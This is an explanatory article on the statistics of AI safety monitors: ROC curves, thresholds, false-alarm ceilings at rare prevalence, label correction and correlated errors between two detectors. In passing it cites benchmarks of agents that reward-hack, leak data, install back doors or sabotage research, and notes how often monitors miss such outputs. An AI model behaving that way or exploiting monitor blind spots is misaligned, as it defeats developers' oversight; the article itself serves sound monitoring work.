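# Combining scores from two correlated detectors of harmful AI outputs when harmful outputs are rare

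## Scores, thresholds and error rates

AI developers and the researchers who test their models use automated detectors to find harmful outputs, such as instructions for an attack or an agent's attempt to cheat on its task. Each detector misses some harmful outputs and flags some benign ones. A common remedy is to score each output with two detectors and combine the scores, in the hope that one will catch what the other misses.

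How much combining the two scores helps depends on how rare harmful outputs are and how often both detectors err on the same outputs. If one output in ten thousand is harmful, false alarms can far outnumber true ones even when the false-alarm rate is low. If the detectors tend to err on the same outputs, the second adds less than it would if their errors were independent. Doctors face the same problem when they screen for a rare disease with two imperfect tests, and medical statisticians worked out much of the method for handling it.

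### What a monitor returns

A detector is anything that gives an item a score meant to be higher when the target event is present. A monitor is a detector that scores the outputs or actions of an AI system.

Some monitors are prompted models, which are general-purpose language models instructed to read an output and reply with a verdict. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source testing tool in which a judge model reads each transcript and rates from 1 to 10 how strongly a given behaviour appears. Other monitors are classifiers trained on labelled examples of harmful and benign text. Qwen3Guard, introduced in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025), was trained on more than a million samples and classifies text as safe, controversial or unsafe. A probe is a much smaller classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes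 as it processes text. The monitored model computes these numbers anyway, so only the probe itself adds computation (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). Google now runs such probes in Gemini, its main language model.

A probe outputs a real number. A language model can do the same if the developer has access to the probabilities the model assigns to words. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, gave a prompted model two continuations, one calling a conversation high-stakes and the other calling it low-stakes, and converted their relative likelihoods into a score between 0 and 1. For conversations in which people tried to get harmful replies from a model, one experiment in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) uses as its score the probability that Llama Guard, a trained classifier,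 assigns to the word "safe".

Most prompted monitors use a cruder method and ask the model to write a whole number on a short scale. These scores are ordinal, meaning that a 9 ranks above an 8 and an 8 above a 7, but the two steps may not be equal in size. Decent evidence supports treating the scores only as ranks. In *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), one judge model rated identical answers on thirteen numerical scales, and the averages differed even after conversion to a common range of 0 to 100. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results*, a guide to the auditing tool Petri, advises users to compare scores between runs under the same rubric and to put less weight on the absolute score from 1 to 10.

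Short scales also produce ties. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, asked twelve judge models to rate pairs of answers to 5,000 prompts. GPT-4 had already preferred one answer in each pair. On a five-point scale, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 gave the preferred answer a higher rating in 50% of pairs and the same rating as the other answer in about 43%. On a ten-point scale, ties fell to about 27%. The judges rated quality, not harmfulness, but a harm monitor that gives whole-number scores will produce ties for the same reason.

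A finer scale may not help, since *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that human and model graders agreed best on a scale of 0 to 5. Some judges also change their scores when they grade the same output again. In tests by Girrbach and colleagues, even the most consistent models gave their most frequent rating in fewer than 80% of repeated runs. Among the newer models that Gupta and colleagues tested, Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score for a transcript, but GPT-5 often did.

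### From a score to a flag

To act on a score, someone has to turn it into a yes or a no. The threshold is the score at or above which the monitor flags an item. Bloom sets it at 7, so a transcript rated 7 or higher counts as showing the behaviour.

Two rates describe how a monitor performs at a given threshold. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful items that the monitor flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign items that it flags. TPR is called sensitivity in medicine and often recall in computer science. One minus FPR is called specificity in medicine. The TPR and FPR at one threshold together make up an operating point.

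Describing a detector's performance at a given threshold takes both the true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR). *Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis* (Metz, 2006), an introduction for radiologists, gives the standard warning against using percentage correct instead: if 1% of patients have a disease, a test that calls everybody healthy is 99% accurate. TPR and FPR avoid this problem because each is calculated from one class only. They don't change when the disease becomes rarer or more common, as long as the threshold stays the same and the cases within each class stay similar.

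Lowering the threshold raises both rates or leaves them unchanged. Developers choose a threshold by weighing missed harmful outputs against false alarms, and they do so openly. Anthropic deliberately set the safety classifiers on one of its Claude models to block requests that were probably harmless, a policy that its *Redeploying Fable 5* calls a "safety margin". In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, also from Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) instead set thresholds so that their classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chats. Nearly all of those chats are presumably benign, so the FPR is about 0.1%.

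Qwen3Guard shows how much the choice of operating point can matter. It has three labels and two modes. Strict mode counts "controversial" as unsafe, and loose mode counts it as safe. The Qwen Team compared the modes on sets of user prompts by F1, which averages recall with the share of flags that are correct. With the largest version of the model, loose mode scored higher on ToxicChat (82.8 against 68.9) and strict mode scored higher on Aegis (91.4 against 76.0). The sets differ in what their labellers counted as unsafe and in how much unsafe material they contain.

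### An ROC curve from five ratings

A detector's TPR and FPR at a single operating point depend on both how well it separates the classes and how cautiously someone set its threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR over all thresholds, which shows how well the detector separates the classes regardless of the threshold chosen.

*The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) gives the classic small example. One reader rated computed tomography (CT) images from 109 patients with neurological problems on a scale from 1 (definitely normal) to 5 (definitely abnormal). Of the patients, 58 were in fact normal and 51 abnormal. The receiver operating characteristic curve comes from counting the normal and abnormal images flagged at each threshold, first flagging only the images rated 5, then those rated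 4 or 5, and so on down.

| Rating used as threshold | Normal images with this rating | Abnormal images with this rating | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, definitely abnormal | 2 | 33 | 2/58 = 3.4% | 33/51 = 64.7% |
| 4, probably abnormal | 11 | 11 | 13/58 = 22.4% | 44/51 = 86.3% |
| 3, questionable | 6 | 2 | 19/58 = 32.8% | 46/51 = 90.2% |
| 2, probably normal | 6 | 2 | 25/58 = 43.1% | 48/51 = 94.1% |
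| 1, definitely normal | 33 | 3 | 58/58 = 100% | 51/51 = 100% |

The last row flags every image, which needs no reader, so five categories give four useful operating points. A ten-point scale gives nine, or fewer if the judge never uses some of the numbers.

When events are rare, the top of the scale matters most. The strictest threshold in the table flags 3.4% of the normal images, and the next strictest flags 22.4%. A hospital that could tolerate an FPR of only 1% therefore has no suitable threshold. It could flag a random 29% of the images rated 5, which would bring the FPR down to 1%, but the TPR would fall to 19%. The straight line between two neighbouring points on the plot shows the rates that such random flagging can achieve. A reader who split category 5 into "abnormal" and "unmistakably abnormal" could probably do better, because the new top category would contain a higher proportion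 of abnormal images. A monitor that gives its highest score to one benign output in thirty has the same problem, and finer scores at the top would probably help there too.

### The area under the curve

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) summarizes the curve in one number. It is 0.5 for a detector that guesses at random and 1 for one that separates the classes perfectly. The AUC equals the probability that a random harmful output scores higher than a random benign one, with ties counting as half.

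The CT table is small enough to check this. Pairing each of the 51 abnormal images with each of the 58 normal ones gives 2,958 pairs. The abnormal image has the higher rating in 2,487 of them, the normal image has the higher rating in 161, and the ratings tie in 310. Adding half the ties to the 2,487 gives 2,642, which is 0.893 of all pairs. The area under straight lines joining the operating points is exactly the same. Hanley and McNeil also fitted a smooth curve to the data, with an area of 0.911. Its area is larger because the coarse rating scale gives only a few operating points, and straight lines between them lie below a curve that bulges upwards.

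The AUC depends only on rankings, so it suits ordinal scores well, but it averages over the entire range of FPR, most of which is of little practical use. Metz warns that when two ROC curves cross, the detector with the larger area can be the worse one in the range that matters. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) reports a similar case among AI monitors. It compares a prompted judge with a small trained classifier at spotting agents that had collected their reward through an exploit. The AUCs were almost equal, at 0.951 for the judge and 0.947 for the classifier, but at an FPR of 5% the judge caught 71% of the exploits and the classifier 83%. When harmful outputs are rare, the TPR at a low FPR is therefore more useful than the AUC.

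### Prevalence, predictive value and likelihood ratio

Prevalence is the share of items that are harmful in the population where the detector runs. The positive predictive value (PPV), also called precision, is the share of flagged items that are harmful. It depends on prevalence, TPR and FPR. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a given score or flag is for a harmful item than for a benign one.

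In the CT data, a rating of 5 has a likelihood ratio of about 19, since 64.7% of abnormal images received it against 3.4% of normal ones. A rating of 4, "probably abnormal", has a ratio of only 1.1, so it was barely more common among abnormal images than among normal ones. Adjacent ratings on an ordinal scale can therefore differ greatly in how strongly they indicate an abnormality.

### Monitors A and B

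Published results rarely include everything needed to follow a calculation from start to finish, so the worked example uses two invented monitors, A and B. Each monitor assigns every output a continuous degree of suspicion but reports only the band it falls into, as an ordinal score. Hanley and McNeil thought of their CT reader in the same way.

For each monitor, the hidden variable follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and its mean is 0 for benign outputs and 2 for harmful ones. The two bell curves overlap, and the threshold is a movable vertical line across them. To the right of the line, the area under the benign curve is the FPR and the area under the harmful curve is the TPR.

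All the single-monitor figures follow from this. Write Φ(x) for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. To get the AUC, take a random harmful output and a random benign one and subtract the second value from the first. The difference is normal with mean 2 and variance 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2, about 1.414. The harmful output wins when the difference is above zero, which gives

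AUC = Φ(2/√2) = Φ(1.414) = 0.921.

For the TPR at an FPR of 1%, first find the threshold that 1% of benign outputs exceed. Normal tables put it at 2.326. That is 0.326 above the harmful mean, and 37% of harmful outputs lie beyond it:

TPR = 1 − Φ(2.326 − 2) = 0.37.

At an FPR of 0.1%, the threshold rises to 3.090, which is 1.090 above the harmful mean, and the TPR drops to 14%. The detector misses 86% of harmful outputs at this setting, even though its AUC is above 0.92. The likelihood ratio of a flag, however, rises from 37 at the looser threshold (37% divided by 1%) to about 138 at the stricter one.

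These figures are fairly close to real ones. McKenzie and colleagues looked for high-stakes conversations rather than harmful outputs. At an FPR of 1%, their best probe caught 43% of these conversations and their best language-model monitor caught 55%.

The calculations assume that the bands of the ordinal score are fine enough for a boundary to fall at each threshold they need, and the CT scale would not meet this assumption. They also assume that scores have equal spread in the two classes, so the AUC determines the whole ROC curve. According to Metz, real curves need at least two parameters, one for height and one for asymmetry. Results from the monitors of Belenky and colleagues support this. With equal spreads, their AUCs would imply TPRs of about 76% and 74% at an FPR of 5%, but the measured TPRs were 71% and 83%.

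Monitor B has the same figures as monitor A. How much B can add to A depends on the within-class correlation, which is how closely the two scores move together among harmful outputs only, or among benign outputs only.

Both monitors run on the same deployment of one million outputs, of which 100 are harmful. The prevalence is 0.01%, compared with 47% in the CT sample. On average, either monitor alone would catch 37 of the 100 harmful outputs at an FPR of 1%, and 14 at an FPR of 0.1%.

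## Working out from prevalence how many false alarms are tolerable

At an FPR of 1%, monitor A catches 37 harmful outputs but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 benign ones. Of its 10,036 flags, 37 are correct, a PPV of 0.37%, so a reviewer would read about 270 flagged outputs for each harmful one found. At an FPR of 0.1%, the false alarms fall to 1,000, but the PPV is still only 1.4%.

### From Bayes' theorem to a ceiling on the FPR

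The same count works for any detector. Write π for the prevalence. Out of all items, a share π × TPR are harmful and flagged, and a share (1 − π) × FPR are benign and flagged. The PPV is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

PPV = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

This is an application of Bayes' theorem, which converts the probability of a flag given harm (the TPR) into the probability of harm given a flag (the PPV). The formula is easier to use with odds. Dividing the harmful flags by the benign ones gives

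PPV / (1 − PPV) = π / (1 − π) × TPR / FPR.

The odds that a flag is true equal the prevalence odds times the likelihood ratio of a flag. For monitor A at an FPR of 1%, the prevalence odds are 1 to 9,999 and the likelihood ratio is 37, so the odds that a flag is true are 37 to 9,999, or about 1 to 270. Because the likelihood ratio doesn't depend on prevalence, a developer can rank detectors by PPV without knowing the prevalence, but needs to know it to judge whether the best detector is good enough.

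Rearranging the odds form gives the highest FPR compatible with a wanted PPV:

highest FPR = TPR × π / (1 − π) × (1 − PPV) / PPV.

Suppose a developer wants half of all flags to be correct, the prevalence is 1 in 10,000 and the TPR is 80%. The last factor is then 1, and the ceiling is 0.8/9,999, or about 0.008%. At that ceiling, a million outputs would produce 80 correct flags and 80 false alarms, or one false alarm for every 12,500 benign outputs. The table gives the ceiling for other cases, all at a TPR of 80%.

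| Prevalence | PPV of 1% | PPV of 10% | PPV of 50% | PPV of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 80% | 7.3% | 0.81% | 0.09% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.9% | 0.72% | 0.08% | 0.009% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.79% | 0.072% | 0.008% | 0.0009% |

The 80% in the first row is for a detector that flags items at random. When one item in a hundred is harmful, 1% of those flags are correct.

Holding the TPR at 80% makes the problem look easier than it is, since raising the threshold to lower the FPR lowers the TPR too. Monitor A's own figures, for the deployment with 100 harmful outputs, look like this:

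| FPR | Harmful outputs caught | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37 | 9,999 | 0.37% |
| 0.1% | 14 | 1,000 | 1.4% |
| 0.01% | 4.3 | 100 | 4.1% |
| 0.0011% | 1.3 | 11 | 10% |
| 0.0000034% | 0.03 | 0.03 | 50% |

To reach a PPV of 50%, monitor A would need a threshold so strict that it caught one harmful output in every 29 deployments of this size, even though its AUC is 0.92. The last rows depend heavily on the assumption of normal distributions, which nobody can check so far out in the tails. A real monitor might do better if some harmful outputs are blatant, or worse if a few odd benign outputs get the top score.

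Checking that a detector's FPR is below a very low ceiling also takes a lot of data. If a detector raises no false alarms on n benign items, the 95% upper confidence limit on its FPR is about 3/n. Showing that the FPR is below 0.008% therefore takes about 37,500 benign items with no false alarms.

### The base-rate fallacy

The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of ignoring prevalence, also called the base rate, when judging what a positive result means. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this point to computer security. It starts with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of having it.

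Intrusion detection systems search computer logs for signs of a break-in. Axelsson imagined a small site that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions that each affect ten records, so the prevalence is 2 in 100,000. With a TPR of 100%, an FPR of 1 in 100,000 gives a PPV of about 66%. Lowering the TPR to 70% reduces the PPV only to 58%, but raising the FPR to 1 in 1,000 reduces it to about 2%, even with a TPR of 100%. In an earlier version of the article, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), Axelsson doubted that even rule-based systems could reach an FPR of 1 in 100,000 while catching at least half of the intrusions.

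The site and its numbers were assumptions, since figures on real intrusions were hard to get, but the conclusion that the FPR matters most doesn't depend on the exact numbers. The TPR can't exceed 100%, so improving it from 50% can at most double the odds that a flag is correct. The FPR can fall by a factor of ten or a thousand, which raises those odds by the same factor if the TPR stays the same.

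Because harmful outputs are rare, the absence of a flag also looks more reassuring than it is. At an FPR of 1%, 99.994% of the outputs that monitor A leaves unflagged are benign. But 99.99% of all outputs are benign, and monitor A misses 63 of the 100 harmful ones.

### What studies of AI detectors find

Three benchmarks from 2026 report a positive predictive value (PPV) for AI detectors at a stated prevalence, but none measured that prevalence where the detector would run.

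*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors for coding agents, AI systems that write and run code over many steps. Language models generated the trajectories (step-by-step records of an agent's work) from a catalogue of 127 incident patterns. In a rogue trajectory, the agent departs from its task in a harmful way, for example by leaking data or installing a back door. The monitors ran on 108 rogue trajectories and 108 clean ones of the same tasks. A prompted judge, GPT-4.1-mini, had a TPR of 95.4% and an FPR of 5.6%. A set of 847 text-matching rules had a TPR of 86.1% and an FPR of 77.8%.

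At a prevalence of 8.1%, Felicia and colleagues calculated a PPV of about 0.60 for the judge and 0.089 for the rules. The rules were therefore hardly better than picking trajectories at random, despite their high TPR. The 8.1% is the share of rogue trajectories in a larger test set that the team assembled themselves. They call it conservative because published failure rates for agents are higher, from 23.9% to 82.2%. But those rates come partly from tests built to provoke harmful behaviour, so they are weak evidence about ordinary use. The judge's PPV is also uncertain. Its FPR of 5.6% comes from six false alarms among 108 clean trajectories, which is compatible with a true FPR from about 2.6% to 11.6%, and so with a PPV from about 0.77 down to 0.42.

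*PreAct-Bench* (2026) gives monitors a harder task. GPT-5-mini wrote its pairs of ethical and unethical trajectories, which cover academia, law, cybersecurity, politics and daily life. The monitor sees only the steps before the first openly unethical action and has to predict whether one is coming. At a prevalence of 8%, the open-weight model Gemma3-27B had a precision of 34.9% and missed 13.9% of the unethical trajectories. GPT-5.4 had a precision of 100% but missed 30.8%. *PreAct-Bench* set targets of at least 70% precision and no more than 25% missed, and no model tested met both targets.

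The 8% is roughly the share of malicious messages that earlier studies found in collections of real user chats. The paper acknowledges that the rate at which users ask for bad things is not the rate at which models do them, but uses it as the closest available substitute. GPT-5.4's perfect precision may not hold at a lower prevalence. Even if the model had flagged none of a thousand ethical trajectories, its true FPR could be as high as 0.3%. That FPR would give a PPV of about 95% at a prevalence of 8%, but only about 2% at a prevalence of 0.01%.

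The third benchmark, *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), tests detection of false citations, which language models often invent. It contains 2,526 bibliography entries. The valid ones come from a computer science database, and most of the false ones are either altered valid entries or fictional ones that a language model wrote. On the main split of 1,119 entries, GPT-5.1 caught 83.7% of the false citations and flagged 41.1% of the valid ones. At a prevalence of 2%, its PPV is 4.0%, so about 24 of every 25 flags are false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 47.6% but had an FPR of 5.0%, so its PPV at the same prevalence is 16.3%. A low FPR isn't enough by itself. A simple check of whether an entry's identifier exists had the lowest FPR, 4.3%, but caught so few false citations that its PPV is 9.4%.

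Kim and colleagues treat the 2% prevalence as a loose estimate. For citations it is probably too high, which makes the resulting PPVs too optimistic. One audit found invented citations in 53 (1.1%) of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, and since a paper cites many works, the share of citations that are invented must be far lower. At a prevalence of 0.5%, GPT-5.1's PPV is 1.0%. Prevalence and FPR have to refer to the same unit, whether that is a citation, a message or a whole conversation.

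The odds form makes it easy to adjust these results to the prevalence in the worked example. The FPR for Gemma3-27B below is calculated from its published precision and miss rate.

| Detector | TPR | FPR | TPR/FPR | PPV at the study's prevalence | PPV at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini judge (StepShield) | 95.4% | 5.6% | 17 | 60% at 8.1% | 0.17% |
| 847 rules (StepShield) | 86.1% | 77.8% | 1.1 | 8.9% at 8.1% | 0.011% |
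| Gemma3-27B (PreAct-Bench) | 86.1% | 14% | 6.2 | 34.9% at 8% | 0.06% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (HALLMARK) | 47.6% | 5.0% | 9.5 | 16.3% at 2% | 0.10% |
| GPT-5.1 (HALLMARK) | 83.7% | 41.1% | 2.0 | 4.0% at 2% | 0.02% |

The tasks differ, so the rows don't rank the models, but they do show how much PPV can depend on the assumed prevalence. Monitor A at an FPR of 1% would have a PPV of 76% if 8% of outputs were harmful, compared with 0.37% in its actual deployment. Other kinds of detector show the same pattern. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports that one detector of hijacked agents, with an AUC of 0.879, gave 12.2 false alerts for every true one at a 2% attack rate.

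Combining detectors can lower the PPV. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares a single detector of AI-generated images with an ensemble. At a prevalence of 1%, the ensemble's PPV was 0.13, compared with 0.57 for the single detector, because the ensemble's FPR was 9.4 times as high.

FPRs also drift. Kim and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 on the same entries in May and September 2026, and its FPR rose from 7.2% to 15.4%. If its TPR stayed the same, this increase would roughly halve its PPV at a prevalence of 2%. A developer who sets a threshold close to the ceiling needs to remeasure the FPR periodically.

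### What a flag triggers

No single PPV is high enough for every purpose. Suppose that acting on a benign output costs one unit and that letting a harmful one through costs 1,000. If a flagged output has probability p of being harmful, acting costs (1 − p) × 1 on average and doing nothing costs p × 1,000. Acting is cheaper as soon as p exceeds 1 in 1,001, so a PPV of 1% would be ample. If the two errors cost the same, p has to exceed 50%. (The PPV is an average over all flags, and an output that only just reaches the threshold is less likely to be harmful than the average flag.)

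When a flag makes the system refuse, a false alarm turns away a user with a legitimate request. The developer can then limit the FPR directly, since it is the share of legitimate traffic that the system refuses. Cunningham and colleagues set such a limit when they allowed their classifier to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats. At that FPR and a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, even a perfect TPR would give 100 correct refusals and 1,000 wrong ones per million outputs, a PPV of 9%. That PPV may be acceptable if the harm is grave and a refusal delays the user by a minute, but it would be too low if a flag closed the user's account.

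Human review capacity limits the number of flags. If a team can read 500 flagged outputs per million, the FPR can't be much above 0.05%, regardless of the target PPV. At that FPR, Monitor A catches about 10 of the 100 harmful outputs, and 2% of its flags are correct.

Reviewers also have to keep paying attention, because those who expect false alarms may dismiss a true one. Axelsson knew of no experiments on this in intrusion detection, but studies of operators in power stations and factories suggested that most would stop trusting an alarm well before half of its alerts were false.

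In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), human auditors flagged 30 of 55 sabotaged cases and 17 of 49 benign ones. If those rates held at a prevalence of 1%, only 1.6% of their flags would be correct. The paper offers this as an illustration rather than a forecast, since the auditors were told to start from a 50% chance of sabotage and might well behave differently if they expected it to be rare.

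Kim and colleagues recommend a citation checker with a low FPR when reviewers' time is the main constraint, and one with a high TPR when a missed fabrication is much worse than an extra check or when a later stage of human review can handle the false alarms. They also point out that a flag amounts to an accusation against a named author, so they recommend using it only to prompt a human check.

If a flag only triggers a second check that takes little effort, a very low PPV can be acceptable, because rechecking monitor A's 10,036 flags takes about 1% of the work of running the second check on every output.

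### When the prevalence is unknown

Developers rarely know the prevalence of harmful outputs, so they can calculate the PPV over a range of prevalences to avoid overstating their certainty. While the PPV is small, it is nearly proportional to prevalence. At an FPR of 0.1%, monitor A's PPV is 0.14% if one output in 100,000 is harmful, 1.4% if one in 10,000 is, and 12% if one in 1,000 is. If the plan for handling flags works across the whole range, the developer doesn't need a better estimate of prevalence.

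Otherwise, somebody has to label a random sample to estimate the prevalence. At a prevalence of 0.01%, a sample of 10,000 outputs would contain one harmful output on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none. A sample with no harmful outputs still puts an upper limit on the prevalence, by the same rule as for false alarms. If 30,000 random outputs contain nothing harmful, the prevalence is probably below 0.01%. Estimating a prevalence of 0.01% to within 20% either way takes about 96 harmful outputs, which means labelling about 960,000 outputs.

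*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, gets around this. To estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules, Pinterest draws a daily sample that favors items with more views and higher risk scores from existing safety models. It then weights each sampled item in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so an item ten times as likely to be selected counts a tenth as much. With this weighting, a poor risk score makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

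In production, using the risk score raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. In a simulation, weighting by the score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Weighting by its fourth power was too strong and made the interval 2.9 times as wide as weighting by the score did, because a few unlikely items with very large weights dominated the result. A developer could use monitor A's score in the same way to choose which outputs to label.

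### Errors in the labels

Pinterest has a language model do most of the labelling, which makes large samples affordable. The labeller is then itself a detector, with its own TPR and FPR, and the share of items it labels as violating is

measured rate = TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π).

When harmful outputs are rare, false alarms can far outnumber correct detections. If the true prevalence is 0.01% and a labeller has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 0.1%, then in a million outputs it flags 80 of the 100 harmful ones and about 1,000 benign ones. The measured rate is 0.108%, about 11 times the true rate. Misses lower the estimate by at most 20%, but false alarms raise it, relative to the true rate, by roughly the FPR divided by the prevalence, which has no such limit. Dobi and colleagues therefore tune their labelling prompts to minimize the FPR, as long as recall stays acceptable.

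A developer who overestimates prevalence will also overestimate every PPV calculated from it. If the developer used a prevalence of 0.108% when the true prevalence was 0.01%, monitor A at an FPR of 0.1% would appear to have a PPV of 13% instead of 1.4%.

If the labeller's error rates are known, solving the equation for π removes the bias:

π = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the example, it gives (0.108% − 0.1%) / (80% − 0.1%) ≈ 0.01%, the correct prevalence.

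The correction becomes unstable when the labeller barely separates the classes, because the denominator is then close to zero. It also becomes unstable when the measured rate is close to the labeller's FPR, which is the usual problem when events are rare. The numerator is then a small difference between two larger numbers, and any error in the estimated FPR changes it by the same amount. Suppose the developer estimates the FPR from 10,000 outputs known to be benign, of which the labeller wrongly flags 10 on average. If it flags 9, the corrected prevalence is more than twice the true value, and if it flags 11, the corrected prevalence is negative.

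Dobi and colleagues give the variance of the corrected estimate, for error rates that come from independent samples:

variance = [Var(measured rate) + π² × Var(TPR) + (1 − π)² × Var(FPR)] / (TPR − FPR)².

When π is tiny, uncertainty about the TPR adds almost nothing to the sum, but uncertainty about the FPR counts nearly in full. For this reason, Pinterest spends most of its checking effort on items that don't violate its rules. In the example, reducing the standard error to a fifth of the true prevalence would take about four million verified benign outputs, four times the size of the deployment.

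Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate and applies the correction once the labeller's FPR reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. That is sensible when the FPR is a modest part of the measured rate. In the example, the FPR is over nine-tenths of the measured rate, so the correction is necessary, but it is useless without those millions of checks. The checked items also have to come from the same kind of sample as the measurement, since a labeller may err more often on widely viewed or risky content than on a convenient test set.

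At such a low prevalence, it is more practical to have people check every item the model labels as harmful. In the example, they would check about 1,080 items per million outputs, and the only bias left from the model would come from the 20% of harmful outputs it missed. If reviewers wrongly confirmed 5% of the thousand false positives, however, they would add 50 false cases to the 80 real ones. Such mistakes are plausible because Pinterest's experts find that the labeller's false positives are rarely harmless content and mostly fall close to the policy line, where human reviewers are likely to have difficulty too.

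## Measuring how far two detectors make the same errors

At an FPR of 1%, monitors A and B each miss 63 of the 100 harmful outputs in the deployment. If they miss the same 63, adding B at that threshold catches no more harmful outputs. If their errors are independent, both miss a given harmful output with probability 0.63 × 0.63, so together they miss about 40. False alarms can overlap too. Each monitor flags 9,999 benign outputs. The other monitor would also flag about 100 of these if the errors were independent, and all of them if the errors were identical.

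### Correlation within each class

A pair of monitors can share many false alarms and few misses, or the reverse, so each class needs its own measurement. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* models two medical tests this way, with one covariance for people who have the disease and another for people who don't. For two monitors, the corresponding formulas are

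share of harmful outputs that both flag = TPR of A × TPR of B + covariance among harmful outputs

share of benign outputs that both flag = FPR of A × FPR of B + covariance among benign outputs.

A covariance of zero means the errors are independent within that class. A positive covariance among harmful outputs raises the share that both detectors catch and the share that both miss by the same amount, because each detector's true positive rate stays fixed.

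*Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* reports that when two tests are positively correlated, the second test's sensitivity is higher among patients whom the first test caught and lower among those it missed. Suppose that the hidden variables behind A and B correlate at 0.5 among harmful outputs. B still catches 37% of harmful outputs overall, but it catches 58% of those that A catches and only 25% of those that A misses. The number that escape both detectors rises from 39 to 47 per 100 harmful outputs.

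Two detectors' errors are likely to be somewhat correlated, because some items are harder to classify than others. An early tumour may be too small for either test to detect, and any monitor may miss a subtly harmful output. According to *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, independence can reasonably be assumed only for tests based on different biology, such as examining tissue by eye and looking for a pathogen's genes. The nearest equivalent among monitors might be a probe that reads activations and a prompted model that reads text, but both could still misjudge the same ambiguous outputs.

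*A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) gives real counts from patients with bowel symptoms who took the same stool test twice. Hospital records later showed which of them had cancer.

| | Both positive | Only first positive | Only second positive | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer (10 patients) | 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No cancer (1,299 patients) | 63 | 66 | 48 | 1,122 |

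The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no results. If the tests are positive with probabilities p and q, then

phi = (share positive on both − p × q) / √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q)).

Phi is 0.667 among the patients with cancer and 0.479 among those without. If the tests were independent, about 11 patients without cancer would have tested positive on both, but 63 did. Across all 1,309 patients, phi is 0.51, close to the figure for patients without cancer because they make up 99% of the total.

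The phi of 0.667 was calculated from only ten people. If the second test had caught the one cancer that both tests missed, phi would have been −0.11. A developer with few confirmed harmful outputs has the same problem, and shared misses are usually much harder to measure than shared false alarms.

### How pooling the classes creates correlation

Developers often test detectors on a set that is half harmful and half benign. Two good detectors' scores will correlate strongly across such a set even when their errors are independent, because both give harmful outputs higher scores.

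Monitors A and B show how large the effect is. Each hidden variable is the class mean, 0 or 2, plus an error with variance 1. When half the outputs in a set are harmful, the class mean has variance ½ × ½ × 2² = 1, so each hidden variable has variance 1 + 1 = 2. If the errors are independent, the two hidden variables share only the class mean, and their covariance is 1. The pooled correlation is therefore 1/2, although the correlation within each class is zero.

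If the within-class correlation is ρ in both classes and the class mean has variance v, then

pooled correlation = (ρ + v) / (1 + v).

In the half-harmful set, v is 1, so a within-class correlation of 0.5 becomes a pooled correlation of 0.75, and one of −0.5 becomes +0.25. In the deployment, where one output in 10,000 is harmful, v is only 0.0004. The pooled correlation there is almost exactly the correlation among benign outputs, so it carries practically no information about harmful outputs that both detectors miss.

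The pooled correlation also hides differences between the classes. In the half-harmful set, it is 0.65 for a pair of detectors with a correlation of 0.6 among benign outputs and zero among harmful ones. It is still 0.65 for a pair with those two values swapped, although the first pair shares false alarms and the second shares misses.

Correlating errors instead of scores doesn't solve the problem. At an FPR of 1%, A and B each misclassify about 63% of harmful outputs and 1% of benign ones. Over the whole half-harmful set, the phi coefficient between their errors is 0.44 even if the errors are independent within each class, simply because both monitors are wrong more often on harmful outputs.

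Mixing easy and hard cases within a class can also make two monitors' errors correlate. If half the harmful outputs in a test set are blatant and half are subtle, both monitors will tend to miss the subtle ones. Those shared misses are real, but their number depends on the mix, so the measured correlation will apply to the deployment only if the mix there is similar.

### Measures for ordinal scores

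Spearman's rank correlation replaces each score with its rank, giving tied items their average rank, and then correlates the ranks. It measures how similarly two detectors order the items, so it suits ordinal scores. Within the benign class, however, nearly all the ranks belong to outputs that would not be flagged at any sensible threshold.

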